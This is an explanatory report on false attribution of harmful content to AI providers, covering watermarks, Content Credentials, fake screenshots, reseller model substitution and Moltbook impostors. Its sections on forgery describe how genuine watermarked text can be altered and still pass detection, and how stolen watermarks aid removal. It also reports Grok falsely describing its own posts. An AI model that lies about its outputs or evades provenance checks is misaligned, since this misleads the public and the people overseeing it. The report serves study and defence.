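# False attribution of harmful content to an AI provider

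## How content is traced to an AI provider

False attribution of harmful content to an AI provider means blaming a company's AI model for a text, image or conversation that the model did not produce, or did not produce in the way the accuser claims. Judging such a claim requires evidence that links the content to one company's model rather than to another model or a person. Several kinds of evidence can do this, and they differ greatly in who can create them and who can check them.

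In November 2024, CBS News reported that during a homework session, Google's chatbot Gemini had told a graduate student in Michigan to die. Screenshots of the reply spread quickly. Some readers wondered whether they were genuine, and others whether the student had steered the chatbot into the reply. Google acknowledged the reply, and a copy of the conversation on its own site removed most of the doubt about whether the screenshots were genuine, but little of the doubt about whether the student had steered the chatbot.

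A model is the trained program that turns a prompt (the text or files a user gives it) into new text, images or sound. The provider is the company that develops the model and offers it under its own name, such as Anthropic for Claude, OpenAI for the models behind ChatGPT, and Google for Gemini. Many people use a model only through another business's product, such as an airline's help desk or a tutoring app. That business pays to use the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and adds instructions that the customer never sees. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content makes a similar distinction, with one part for providers and another for "deployers" of AI tools, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that businesses building on Claude must assess their own legal duties, and OpenAI's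 *EU AI Act* states the same for its customers.

Anthropic applies its text mark at the level of the model, so a reply from the tutoring app carries the same mark as a reply from Claude's own website. The mark identifies the provider but not the business whose hidden instructions may have shaped the reply.

### The kinds of evidence

Most accusations start from a screenshot or a pasted transcript. Anyone can make either without using a chatbot, and a screenshot gives investigators little to check. If the passage is long enough, an investigator with access to the right detector could in principle transcribe the text and test it for a watermark.

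A share link opens a copy of a conversation on the provider's own site. The account holder creates the link, and anyone who has it can read the page. Because the provider hosts the page, it is good evidence that the exchange took place. The page may leave out instructions that the user set elsewhere in the account, and the user can usually take it down.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the provider's software adds to text, images or audio as the model generates them. In text, the pattern is in the choices between words that would work equally well. Adding and finding the watermark both depend on a secret watermark key, so normally only the provider can add it, and only the provider and anyone it lets use its detector (the program that tests for the watermark) can check for it.

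Content Credentials are cryptographically signed metadata, attached to a file, that record which tool made or processed it. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) divides the work among products that create the credentials, products that read and verify them, and authorities that issue the signing certificates. Any software that supports the standard can read the credentials. Camera makers also use the standard, so a person can't tell whether AI was involved without checking what a credential records and who signed it.

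Commercial detection services such as Pangram judge text by its writing style. They do not have the providers' keys, as Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) points out, and instead look for habits of phrasing, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". Anyone can pay for such a check, but style is a poor guide to which company's model produced a text, because a person can write in the same style or ask a different model to.

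A provider log is the AI provider's record of prompts, outputs, accounts and times. Only the provider writes it, and no one else reads it without a court order or an official inquiry. If the provider still has the entry, the log can link an output to an account and to the full prompt.

### What providers mark at the end of 2026

Most current marking of text began only a few months ago, mainly because the EU's AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to make generated content identifiable by machine. Anthropic signed the accompanying code of practice, which has about 190 other signatories, in July and began marking text with its own version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August mark their text from launch, and Anthropic has been adding the mark to older models.

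Anthropic's current list of supported models includes Claude Fable and Claude Mythos in versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5 and 5.5, and Haiku 5.5. It also includes six older models, Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5, but their text may not carry the mark reliably if a developer has changed the default settings for how the model picks words. The marking applies worldwide because Anthropic doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to a region, and it covers text from supported models used through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Images and other supported file types also get a Content Credential, but only where the platform offers Claude's file-generation tools.

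OpenAI has attached Content Credentials metadata to images since 2024, beginning with its image generator DALL·E 3. On 19 May 2026, it added Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that metadata carries more detail but is easily lost, while a watermark can survive a screenshot. On 31 July, OpenAI began marking supported audio with SynthID alone.

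OpenAI began watermarking text on 5 October, much more narrowly than Anthropic. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a rollout over several weeks of a mark called textGrain, for eligible EU users on every plan. API customers anywhere can switch it on for selected models. OpenAI declined to make it a global default, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". So a ChatGPT reply may be marked in France but not in the United States, while a Claude reply from a supported model should be marked in both.

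Google has the longest record of marking AI content. According to PPC Land, it announced SynthID in August 2023 for a limited set of business customers and extended it to text and video in May 2024. By May 2026, it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, and 60,000 years of audio. Google also began attaching Content Credentials to images from its Nano Banana Pro model in November 2025. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* also lists Meta as an adopter, with signed metadata and its own image watermark.

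A SynthID watermark does not mean that Google's model made the content, because other companies use the technology too. OpenAI uses it for images and audio, NVIDIA uses it for video, and Anthropic uses a related method for text. Anthropic notes that another company's AI would have a different key even if it used watermarking, so a test with Claude's key cannot detect that company's text. For images, OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, advises checking who issued a Content Credential before attributing a picture to a particular provider.

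### Who can run a check

Access follows the type of content more than the company. Files, pictures and sound are open to public checking; text mostly is not.

| Content | Who can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Claude text | Eligible organisations, by application | Detection API in private preview (Anthropic) |
| Claude files | Anyone, free | Browser tool that reads Content Credentials |
| OpenAI images and audio | Anyone | Public web tool, or an API for developers (OpenAI) |
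| OpenAI text | Approved organisations, case by case | Restricted detector |
| Google images, video and audio | Anyone | SynthID Detector, or a question to Gemini, Search or Chrome |

The organisations eligible to check Claude's text include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational bodies and EU civil society groups. Selected companies that must check marks on their own Claude output are also eligible. OpenAI's approved list includes AI research and academic institutions, and Abu-Fadel thinks a newsroom could qualify. She reports that OpenAI gave the risk of false positives and missed watermarks as one reason for restricting access to its detector. A member of the public who sees a harmful paragraph attributed to Claude or ChatGPT must wait for a newspaper, a researcher or the accused company to test it.

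Google has gradually given more people access to its detection tools. Google's *SynthID Detector* announced a portal in 2025 for early testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers. Kohli and Richardson's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (2025) explained that, as of November that year, any user of the app could upload an image and ask whether Google's AI had made it. Google began adding the same kind of check to Search and Chrome in May 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio*. On 7 October 2026, Google launched a standalone site for everyone. Kohli's *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026) presented the site as a way to identify content from Google's AI or its partners' tools.

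A late 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *SynthID* page invited users to upload a "text snippet" to the detector, but Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* mentions only images, video and audio in its description of the public version. When someone asks Gemini about a picture, the app looks for the watermark and also applies "its own reasoning", according to Kohli and Richardson. The chatbot's answer can therefore combine a watermark result with a guess, and anyone who cites it as evidence should find out which part came from the watermark.

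### What the providers say a match means

Anthropic is the most guarded about what a detected mark shows. It writes that a mark is a signal that Claude processed the content, but "not fully conclusive", because people give Claude their own work to proofread, translate or convert, and because someone may have changed the text afterwards. The watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Anthropic's wording for files has softened over time. In August it described the credential as a note that the file "was made or processed with Claude", while the wording in its later public checker, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, is "may have been".

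Axios warned in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that press officers who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format their own releases could end up with an AI signature on them. This is right for translation, where Claude chooses every word, so a match on a translated speech doesn't show who wrote the original. By Anthropic's account, the warning is mostly wrong for a light clean-up, because only the few words Claude changed can carry the mark, and there may be too few of them to detect.

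Between June and December 2026, OpenAI weakened its description of what a match means. In June, it told users on its help page that if the tool found either signal, the image "was generated by OpenAI tools", and added that errors "can happen, but they are rare" (OpenAI). By August, OpenAI's revised page said that a match meant the content was "generated by, or exported from" those tools. As of December, OpenAI says only that its public checker looks for signals that a file "was processed by OpenAI tools", and it uses that phrase for images, audio and PDFs. The December wording would also cover a picture that someone else made and then passed through an OpenAI product, so an accuser who treats a match as proof that OpenAI's tools generated the image is claiming more than the company does.

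OpenAI advises developers to treat a match as evidence of one specific signal, not as a file's full history, and not to infer a prompt, an account or an individual creator from it. OpenAI's tool reports a credential as detected only if OpenAI issued it, it passes verification and it records an act of AI generation. The result may include the model and the time of generation, which a watermark result often cannot.

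Google's wording is the strongest. A sample result reproduced in GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) reads "This media was made with Google AI". Google DeepMind makes a weaker claim in its caption to a picture of the detector, where it describes the video as "created or edited" with Google AI. Someone who posts a screenshot of only the result banner repeats the stronger claim.

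### Why a missing match proves little

When a detector finds no mark, the content may still have come from the provider's model. The companies agree on this and list similar causes. The model may predate marking, or the product or file type may not be supported. For example, the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, noted that OpenAI's tool could not check videos. Saving a file in another format or taking a screenshot can strip the metadata. Compression and cropping can weaken an image watermark, and paraphrase or translation can weaken a text watermark. A very short passage gives a text detector too little evidence, and so does one full of exact facts or code, where the model has few choices about what to write.

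Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) when its makers aim for a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one unmarked passage in a hundred. It therefore misses about 20% of marked passages and finds nothing in 99% of unmarked ones. A missing match is then about five times as likely if the passage never carried the mark (0.99 / 0.20), which is moderate evidence in the provider's favour. Once someone has changed a quarter of the words, detection falls to 17%. At the same false positive rate, the ratio drops to about 1.2 (0.99 / 0.83), so a missing match provides almost no evidence.

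Even the better figure assumes that the text was watermarked. Text from ChatGPT conversations outside the EU generally was not, so a missing match doesn't show whether ChatGPT wrote the passage. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, worried that such tools create false confidence in content marked as genuine. A provider that answered an accusation with "our detector found nothing" would encourage similar false confidence that its model did not write the content.

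Content is hardest to trace when it comes from a model with downloadable weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who runs a copy on their own computers controls how it picks its words, as InfoQ points out, and can leave out the watermark. The company that released the model also has no log of conversations with that copy.

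## What false attribution is, and what it is not

Someone who says that a harmful text "came from the provider's model" is usually making three claims at once:

1. *Generation*: the model generated these exact words or pixels.
2. *Meaning*: nobody changed what they mean afterwards.
3. *Cause*: the model, rather than someone steering it, accounts for the harmful part.

Each claim can fail while the other two hold. Suppose an app advertises Claude but passes its users' questions to a cheaper model, which recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller. Nobody altered the answer or steered the model towards it, but Claude did not generate it. Now suppose Claude writes, "You should not mix these two cleaners", and someone deletes the word "not" before posting it. Claude generated every remaining word, but the post gives the opposite advice. Only the claim about cause fails when a user asks a chatbot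 to repeat an insult word for word and posts the unedited reply as the chatbot's own opinion.

Steering has to mean more than prompting, because every output is a response to a prompt. The claim about cause is false if a person supplied the harmful content, designed the prompt to obtain it, or planted instructions for the model to find. It is true if an ordinary question happens to produce a harmful answer. Leading questions and long role-plays fall in between, and reasonable people will disagree about them.

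### The cases

| Case | What happened | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invented record | Someone typed or drew an exchange that no model produced | Generation |
| Another model under the provider's name | A different model produced the content, and a person or product credited it to the provider | Generation |
| Forged mark | Someone made content from elsewhere pass the provider's watermark detector | Generation |
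| Altered genuine output | Someone changed the meaning of a real output | Meaning |
| Elicited output | A user designed the prompt to produce the harmful content | Cause |
| Injected output | A third party hid instructions in material that the model read | Cause |
| Proofread or translated content | A person wrote the harmful content, and the model corrected or translated it | Cause (and, for proofreading, generation of most of the words) |

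Whether an elicited output leads to a false attribution depends on what the accuser says about it. A security researcher who writes "I got the model to produce this with a specially built prompt" attributes the output correctly, while someone who posts the same reply as a normal answer attributes it falsely. The same goes for injected output, except that the accuser may be sincere, because a user who asks for a summary of a web page can't see the instructions that a stranger hid in it.

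The EU's AI Act also treats light editing separately. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) explains that the Act's marking duty does not apply where a system assists with standard editing and does not substantially alter the user's text or its meaning. A letter that Claude proofread can still carry Claude's watermark, even where the law did not require one.

### Where forgery ends and editing begins

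The line between a forged mark and an altered output is harder to draw than the table suggests. Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, call a watermark unforgeable if an attacker without the key has only a negligible chance of producing content $x$ such that

$$\text{Detect}_k(x) > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad x \notin Q,$$

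where $k$ is the watermark key, $\tau$ is the score at which the detector reports a match, and $Q$ is the set of outputs that the attacker obtained from the model. Read literally, this makes a forgery of any genuine reply with one word changed, because the changed reply is not in $Q$.

*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines a watermark as robust if every text within $\epsilon$ edits of a marked text still passes the detector, except with some small probability $\delta$. If $\epsilon$ is at least one word, an attacker can change a word in a genuine reply and expect the result to pass. So no robust watermark is strictly unforgeable. A watermark can have both properties only if unforgeability covers only text far from any genuine output, which leaves small alterations as a separate problem. Aremu and colleagues exclude that problem from their study.

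Small changes to a watermarked reply can make it false or hostile without removing the watermark. Pang and colleagues had a research model, Llama 2 7B, write a watermarked passage about Alan Turing. They then moved his birth from 1912 to 1950, made him American, and changed a few other words. The detection score stayed at 5.98, well above the threshold of 4. In a larger test with the same model and watermark, 94% of the altered replies still passed. This kind of attack needs only one genuine reply and does not require the watermark key. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes an example in which warm praise became a harsh critique while the score fell only from 0.95 to 0.85. *DualGuard* (2025) points out that the watermark then becomes misleading evidence against the provider it was supposed to protect.

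Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, object to calling such edits forgery, because people routinely mix a model's text with their own and a watermark ought to survive this. They add that the attacker depends on the model to write most of the text, and so can't use the method for topics that the model refuses to discuss. The objection is fair about the number of edits, since correcting a date takes as many as falsifying one. But the two differ in whether the meaning claim still holds, and a detector that only counts favoured words does not test that.

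*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) tested a watermark for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks as a series of actions. It mixed an agent's marked actions with unmarked ones to measure how much genuine material a composite needs to pass the check. Records made up entirely of marked actions passed 83% of the time. The rate fell to at most 44% when three-quarters of the actions were marked, 12% at half, and 4% at a quarter, which is close to the background rate. Copying a whole record is not forgery, since the agent did produce it.

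Some experimental watermarks can test separately whether a model generated a text and whether someone later altered it. *Bileve* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) puts two signals into the same text, a digital signature that almost any edit breaks and a statistical pattern that survives editing. If the signature is broken but the pattern survives, this indicates that the text came from the model and that someone then altered it. If neither is present, the text probably came from elsewhere. If both are intact and the text is harmful, Zhou and colleagues infer that the model's safety mechanisms probably need improvement. The signals are the same whether the prompt was an ordinary question or a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around the model's safety rules), so only evidence about the prompt can settle what caused the harmful output.

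### Chance errors, removal and blaming a user

A detector can report a match by chance, when nobody has forged anything. At a false positive rate of 1%, a newspaper that tests 10,000 unmarked passages should expect about 100 matches. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) distinguishes this kind of error, which could lead to a false accusation against a human writer, from deliberate forgery. The two need different remedies. A provider can make chance matches rarer by raising the detector's threshold, and can estimate their rate by testing ordinary human text. The rate of forgery depends on what attackers choose to do, so a very low false positive rate is no evidence that a particular match is genuine rather than forged.

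Delbianco and colleagues use "false attribution" more narrowly than this report does, to mean only the detector's error. They propose separate limits on how often a detector wrongly reports a mark and how often it wrongly rules one out, and they allow "inconclusive" as an answer. In this report's sense, a chance match becomes a false attribution only when someone relies on it to blame the provider.

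Removing a watermark has the opposite aim. In Pang and colleagues' example, a student strips the mark from an essay to claim it as original work. The model still generated the essay, so attributing it to the provider would be correct but harder to prove. However, *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) found that what an attacker learns in order to forge a watermark also helps to remove it. *MarkSec* (2026) therefore evaluates forgery and removal together, but treats false attribution as the distinctive harm of forgery.

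A forged mark and a missing one should also lead to different responses. *Reject and Report* (2026) proposes four verdicts for images: watermarked, unwatermarked, unverified and forged. An image is "unverified" if it carries the mark but the detector can't check whether the mark belongs to that image, usually because the image has been heavily processed. Only a "forged" verdict sends an alert to the provider, because it means someone has put the mark on different content.

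Blaming the wrong user is a separate problem, and it can happen even when the provider's model did generate the content. Some watermarks encode a customer's identity in the text, and Jovanović and colleagues warn that forging one could incriminate that customer. Anthropic states that its text watermark carries no identifying information. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) argues that no outsider can confirm this, because a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by which key matches, without adding identifying information to the text.

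### Three hard examples

Suppose a man writes a hateful leaflet in Polish, has Claude translate it into English, and posts the translation. A newspaper with access to the detector finds Claude's watermark in it. Claude generated the English words, and nobody has changed them since, but the hatred came from the leaflet's author. The newspaper could truthfully say that Claude translated the leaflet, and a reader might reasonably criticise Anthropic for allowing that. But saying that Claude wrote the leaflet would be a false attribution, even though the detector worked correctly. Nemecek and colleagues list the real-world rate of misattribution from a model's editing of human text as unknown.

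Or a playwright might ask a chatbot for a villain's speech in favour of poisoning the town's water, and someone might post the speech without the request. The quotation is exact and any watermark is genuine, but the speech now looks like the chatbot's own advice, so the meaning claim fails. The crop also hides that the playwright asked for something monstrous. If the missing prompt was a plain question about tap water, however, posting the answer alone leaves the attribution correct.

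The last example looks like an attack on the provider but is not a false attribution. A user with a grudge against an AI company asks its chatbot an ordinary question about a medicine, receives a dangerous answer and publishes it to embarrass the company. Other users who ask the same question get the same answer. All three claims hold, so the attribution is correct regardless of the user's motive.

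### Whether intent matters

One argument for requiring intent is that forgery, in ordinary usage, is something people do on purpose. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) accordingly reserves its term for someone who "deliberately generates" text that a detector will flag. A second, practical argument is that a definition without intent puts a teenager who shares a fake screenshot in good faith in the same category as the person who made it. If companies treated every mistaken report as an attack, users might stop reporting real failures.

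However, a false accusation can damage a provider just as much when the accuser believes it. Technical evidence also seldom reveals a motive, since a log may show that an exchange never took place but not why someone claimed it did. Aremu and colleagues' definition of unforgeability accordingly mentions only what passes the detector. Requiring intent to harm the provider would also leave out people who blame a model simply to excuse themselves. Even the 2023 survey, which requires a deliberate act, lists harm to the developer's reputation only as a possible goal.

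False attribution is any untrue claim that harmful content came from an AI provider, including an honest mistake, so an investigator can establish it from the content and its history. Framing is false attribution made on purpose to harm the provider, and proving it also requires evidence about the person responsible.

### The motives that researchers describe

Since *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* and *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), the most commonly cited motive has been to damage the provider's reputation. Pang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might post fake news on social media and attribute it to a company's model, or put malicious code carrying the company's watermark into public software to make the company appear at fault. Aremu and colleagues add that a provider might face legal liability and regulatory scrutiny over content that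 its own model would have refused to produce.

An attacker might also want to discredit watermarking itself. Large-scale forgery "nullifies the value of the watermark", in the words of Jovanović and colleagues, because a match would no longer distinguish the provider's output from anyone else's. The individual forgeries wouldn't have to be convincing for long. The attacker could even benefit from exposure, since each proven forgery would give the public another reason to doubt genuine matches.

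The remaining motive is denial. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people could attribute their own words to a model to escape responsibility for them. They compare this to an argument by Tesla's lawyers that Elon Musk's recorded statements about self-driving safety might be deepfakes, an argument the court viewed with suspicion. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* that a watermark should make it possible to hold a provider accountable for harmful text from its model, and users accountable for improper use. If watermarks can be forged, providers and users could use a similar defence and claim that a genuine match is a forgery.

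Researchers have assigned these motives to hypothetical attackers; they are not explanations from people who forged a watermark. Jovanović and colleagues knew of no deployed text watermark when they published in 2024, so nobody yet had a practical reason to forge one. People were already faking screenshots, which requires no watermark.

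## Fake screenshots, transcripts and mislabelled models

A person needs only a fake screenshot to blame a provider for a reply its model never generated. In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States. People on social media soon shared screenshots of absurd or dangerous summaries. Google responded in *AI Overviews: About last week* that "a very large number" of faked screenshots were circulating. Some seemed to show dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, but Google wrote that those AI Overviews "never appeared."

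Other strange summaries were real, so absurdity was a poor sign that a summary was fake. A search for how many rocks to eat had produced a summary based on a satirical article, and forum jokes had led to advice such as using glue to stick cheese to pizza.

Google gave no figure for the fakes and did not explain how it had determined that the dangerous summaries never appeared. Unlike outsiders, it could check its own records, but it also had a product to defend. Its admission about the glue makes the denial more believable but doesn't prove it. Most denials of this kind come from the accused company, and nobody has counted how many viral screenshots of AI replies are fake, so incidents like this one can't show how common the problem is.

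Benjamin De Kraker, a former employee of the AI company xAI, posted a screenshot on X of a ChatGPT conversation with an option to shop at Target. The post gained traction, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of ChatGPT says posts appearing to show in-app ads*. In December 2025, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, responded that there were "no live tests for ads" and that any screenshots were "either not real or not ads". The headline of Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Nick Turley denies ChatGPT ad tests, says viral screenshots "not real"* (2025) quoted only the first of these two explanations for the screenshots. But paying users had reported seeing a prompt to connect their accounts to Target, as The Decoder's *OpenAI insists its shopping suggestions shouldn't be seen as advertising* noted. The dispute over the Target prompt was therefore about whether it counted as an ad, not whether it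 was real.

In January 2026, a viral post on X showed what looked like a notice that Anthropic had banned a Claude user and reported them to the authorities. Anthropic denied that the notice was real, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude "Banned and reported to authorities" message isn't real*. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they would need a genuine notice from a banned user to compare with the picture.

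Even if the notice was fake, Anthropic does sometimes suspend legitimate customers. Pato Molina, chief technology officer of the Argentine financial firm Belo, complained publicly that Anthropic had shut down more than 60 of the firm's Claude accounts for no apparent reason. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reported that the firm later regained access and that the suspension had been a false positive.

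### Real events that people took for fakes

In September 2024, a Reddit user posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT seemed to start a conversation by asking about the user's first week at high school. Some readers called it a fake, partly because ChatGPT's interface did not normally let the chatbot write first. OpenAI then confirmed the behaviour to the news site Futurism and said it was a fault in which ChatGPT responded to a message that had failed to send properly and appeared blank.

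People can also use fake screenshots to deny real events. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code Leak* (2026) attributes the leak to a packaging error. In April, a screenshot circulated that falsely presented the leak as a prank. Anyone who believed it would have dismissed a real security failure, so screenshots of a company's denials need as much checking as screenshots of its chatbot's replies.

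### What a fact-checker can test

A fact-checker can compare a screenshot with the real product, including its buttons, model names and the wording of its notices. A detail the product has never had is good evidence of a fake. But companies often change their interfaces and may test features on some users first, so a mismatch may only mean that the fact-checker has a different version. A perfect match is even weaker as evidence that the screenshot is real, because a forger can copy the current design.

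Google instead recommended checking a screenshot by repeating the search. But in the same statement, it announced more than a dozen technical changes, including tighter limits on summaries for nonsensical questions and health topics. Anyone who searched after those changes might not have seen the same summary, even if the screenshot was genuine.

Chatbots are harder to test this way because they choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt produces different replies. If a model gives a particular harmful reply with probability $p$, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ independent attempts is

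$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a model gives a particular reply once in a thousand attempts, a fact-checker who tries 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Failing to reproduce the reply is almost no evidence that the screenshot is fake, because that failure is only about 1.1 times as likely with a fake screenshot as with a real one (1 / 0.90). The fact-checker would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the reply at least once. Viral screenshots also tend to show rare replies, since people share the strangest reply they get and ignore the ordinary ones.

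This calculation assumes that the fact-checker has the same prompt, model version and settings as the original user. But the chatbot may also have drawn on earlier conversations or on instructions saved in the user's account. If the fact-checker gets the same reply, that shows the model can produce it, but the screenshot could still be fake. A forger might choose a mistake that the model often makes, because people will find it easy to believe.

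A share link avoids the problem of randomness because it shows the original exchange. If the address really belongs to Anthropic, the exchange is probably genuine, but the page doesn't identify who typed the prompts or show that Anthropic knew about the text or approved of it. In July 2026, conversations that Claude users had shared by link turned up in search results. A search result may show only a line or two of the page next to Claude's name, and the user may have written those lines. Even on the full page, Claude may be repeating text that the user supplied.

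The lack of a share link is weak evidence of a fake. The user may have deleted the shared page, or may not want to publish the rest of a private conversation. Besides, a share link shows only the conversation, so it could not have settled whether the ban notice was real.

Some people ask the chatbot itself whether it wrote the disputed text. Grok, the chatbot built into X, once answered a question about Elon Musk in the first person, as though it were Musk. The reply went viral, and Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* reported that Grok then gave a false account of what it had posted. A chatbot generates a denial the same way it generates any other reply, and it can't check the disputed text against its earlier replies unless the company has connected it to a record of them.

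### Other models under a provider's name

A transcript can record a model's output accurately but name the wrong model. Resellers offer access to well-known models, sometimes at a discount or in countries where the provider doesn't sell. Their customers see only a model name and the output. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes model substitution as a service using one model while advertising another, intentionally or not.

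*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers used in 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17. Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models on each of three popular resellers, for a total of 24 cases. In each case, they sent a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers best matched a different model from the one advertised. In three more, they matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly.

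For a provider worried about false attribution, 46% overstates the problem. In seven of the 11 cases, the best match was another model from the same company, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other four pointed to a different company:

| Sold as | Answers resembled | Resellers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model | 2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o mini | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
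| DeepSeek-Chat | Google's Gemma 2 9B | 1 |

In 4 of 24 cases, a customer who received a harmful answer would probably have blamed the wrong company. One reseller charged the full official price for the supposed GPT-5.

Errors in the check probably don't explain most of these mismatches. When Zhang and colleagues tested the check on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. But the trial covered only three honest set-ups and three dishonest ones, so the check may do worse on real services. The researchers chose the three resellers partly for their popularity and range of models, so their results don't give a rate for the whole market.

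Even when a reseller's answers match the advertised model, the customer may not be getting the product the provider sells. Answers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model at all three resellers, but accuracy on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam fell from 84% through Google's own service to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning to save money. If so, a dangerous medical answer bought there came from Google's model, but with a setting the reseller chose.

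The resellers' versions scored higher for harmfulness in some tests and lower in others. Under one kind of attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. Under another, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one reseller. A safety researcher who relies on a reseller could therefore blame a provider for failures its model doesn't have, or miss real ones.

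An audit of a reseller may not settle whose model produced a particular answer. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with services that send only some requests to a cheaper model, which no single response can reveal. An auditor has to compare many responses (the method's evaluation used 143,955), and even honest services differ because they run the same model with different settings. Someone with one harmful answer may learn that the reseller sometimes swaps models, but not whether it did so that time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research showing that a weaker model can be trained to fool identity checks, so passing one doesn't prove which model a service is running.

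Asking a model who made it is a much worse test. The answer depends on the model's training data and on any hidden instructions from the business that runs the service. A model trained on text containing many ChatGPT conversations may identify itself as ChatGPT, as users found with the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model in December 2024. A dishonest reseller can also instruct a cheap model to give the name of a more famous one. The reply "I am Claude" is therefore little evidence that Anthropic's model wrote it.

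### People posing as AI agents on Moltbook

Sometimes no model writes the content. Moltbook, a forum that opened in late January 2026, was meant for posts by AI agents only. Its posts about machine consciousness, a new religion and overthrowing humans soon drew worldwide attention. Claude powered many of the agents, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, so a hostile post there could easily have hurt Anthropic's reputation.

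Platformer reported that many of the most widely shared X posts about Moltbook were fake. In one, an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. Several others described agents as wanting to communicate in private, and seemed to be promoting commercial services. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shared one post as an example of the site's remarkable behaviour. *MIT Technology Review* later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it, according to Business Today (2026). Fakes made to sell something were false attributions but not framing, because they were not meant to harm a provider.

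Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was a model or a person, according to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz. Wiz found about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that Wiz's Gal Nagli had used his own agent to register a million users, so the agent count meant little. Nagli had also gained enough access to edit any existing post, before helping the site fix the problem. A post on Moltbook's own pages was therefore much weaker evidence than a share link on a provider's site.

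A verified account wasn't reliable evidence of authorship either. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026) described how a researcher controlled a verified Moltbook account in Grok's name. Any post from it would have appeared to come from xAI's model.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much people were steering activity on the site, using 226,938 posts from its first two weeks. The agents' software was set to check the site at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any time. For each account, Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li treated a ratio below 0.5, which meant regular timing, as a sign of autonomy and a ratio above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous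 and 54.8% looked human-influenced.

Li also traced six viral themes. None began with an account that looked clearly autonomous, and Li attributes four mainly to people, including the anti-human manifestos. The evidence on the manifestos is indirect. The first account to post one had mixed posting times, so Li relies on a drop in such posts from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents. People may have lost interest in promoting the manifestos, as Li argues, but a passing trend among the agents could also explain the drop.

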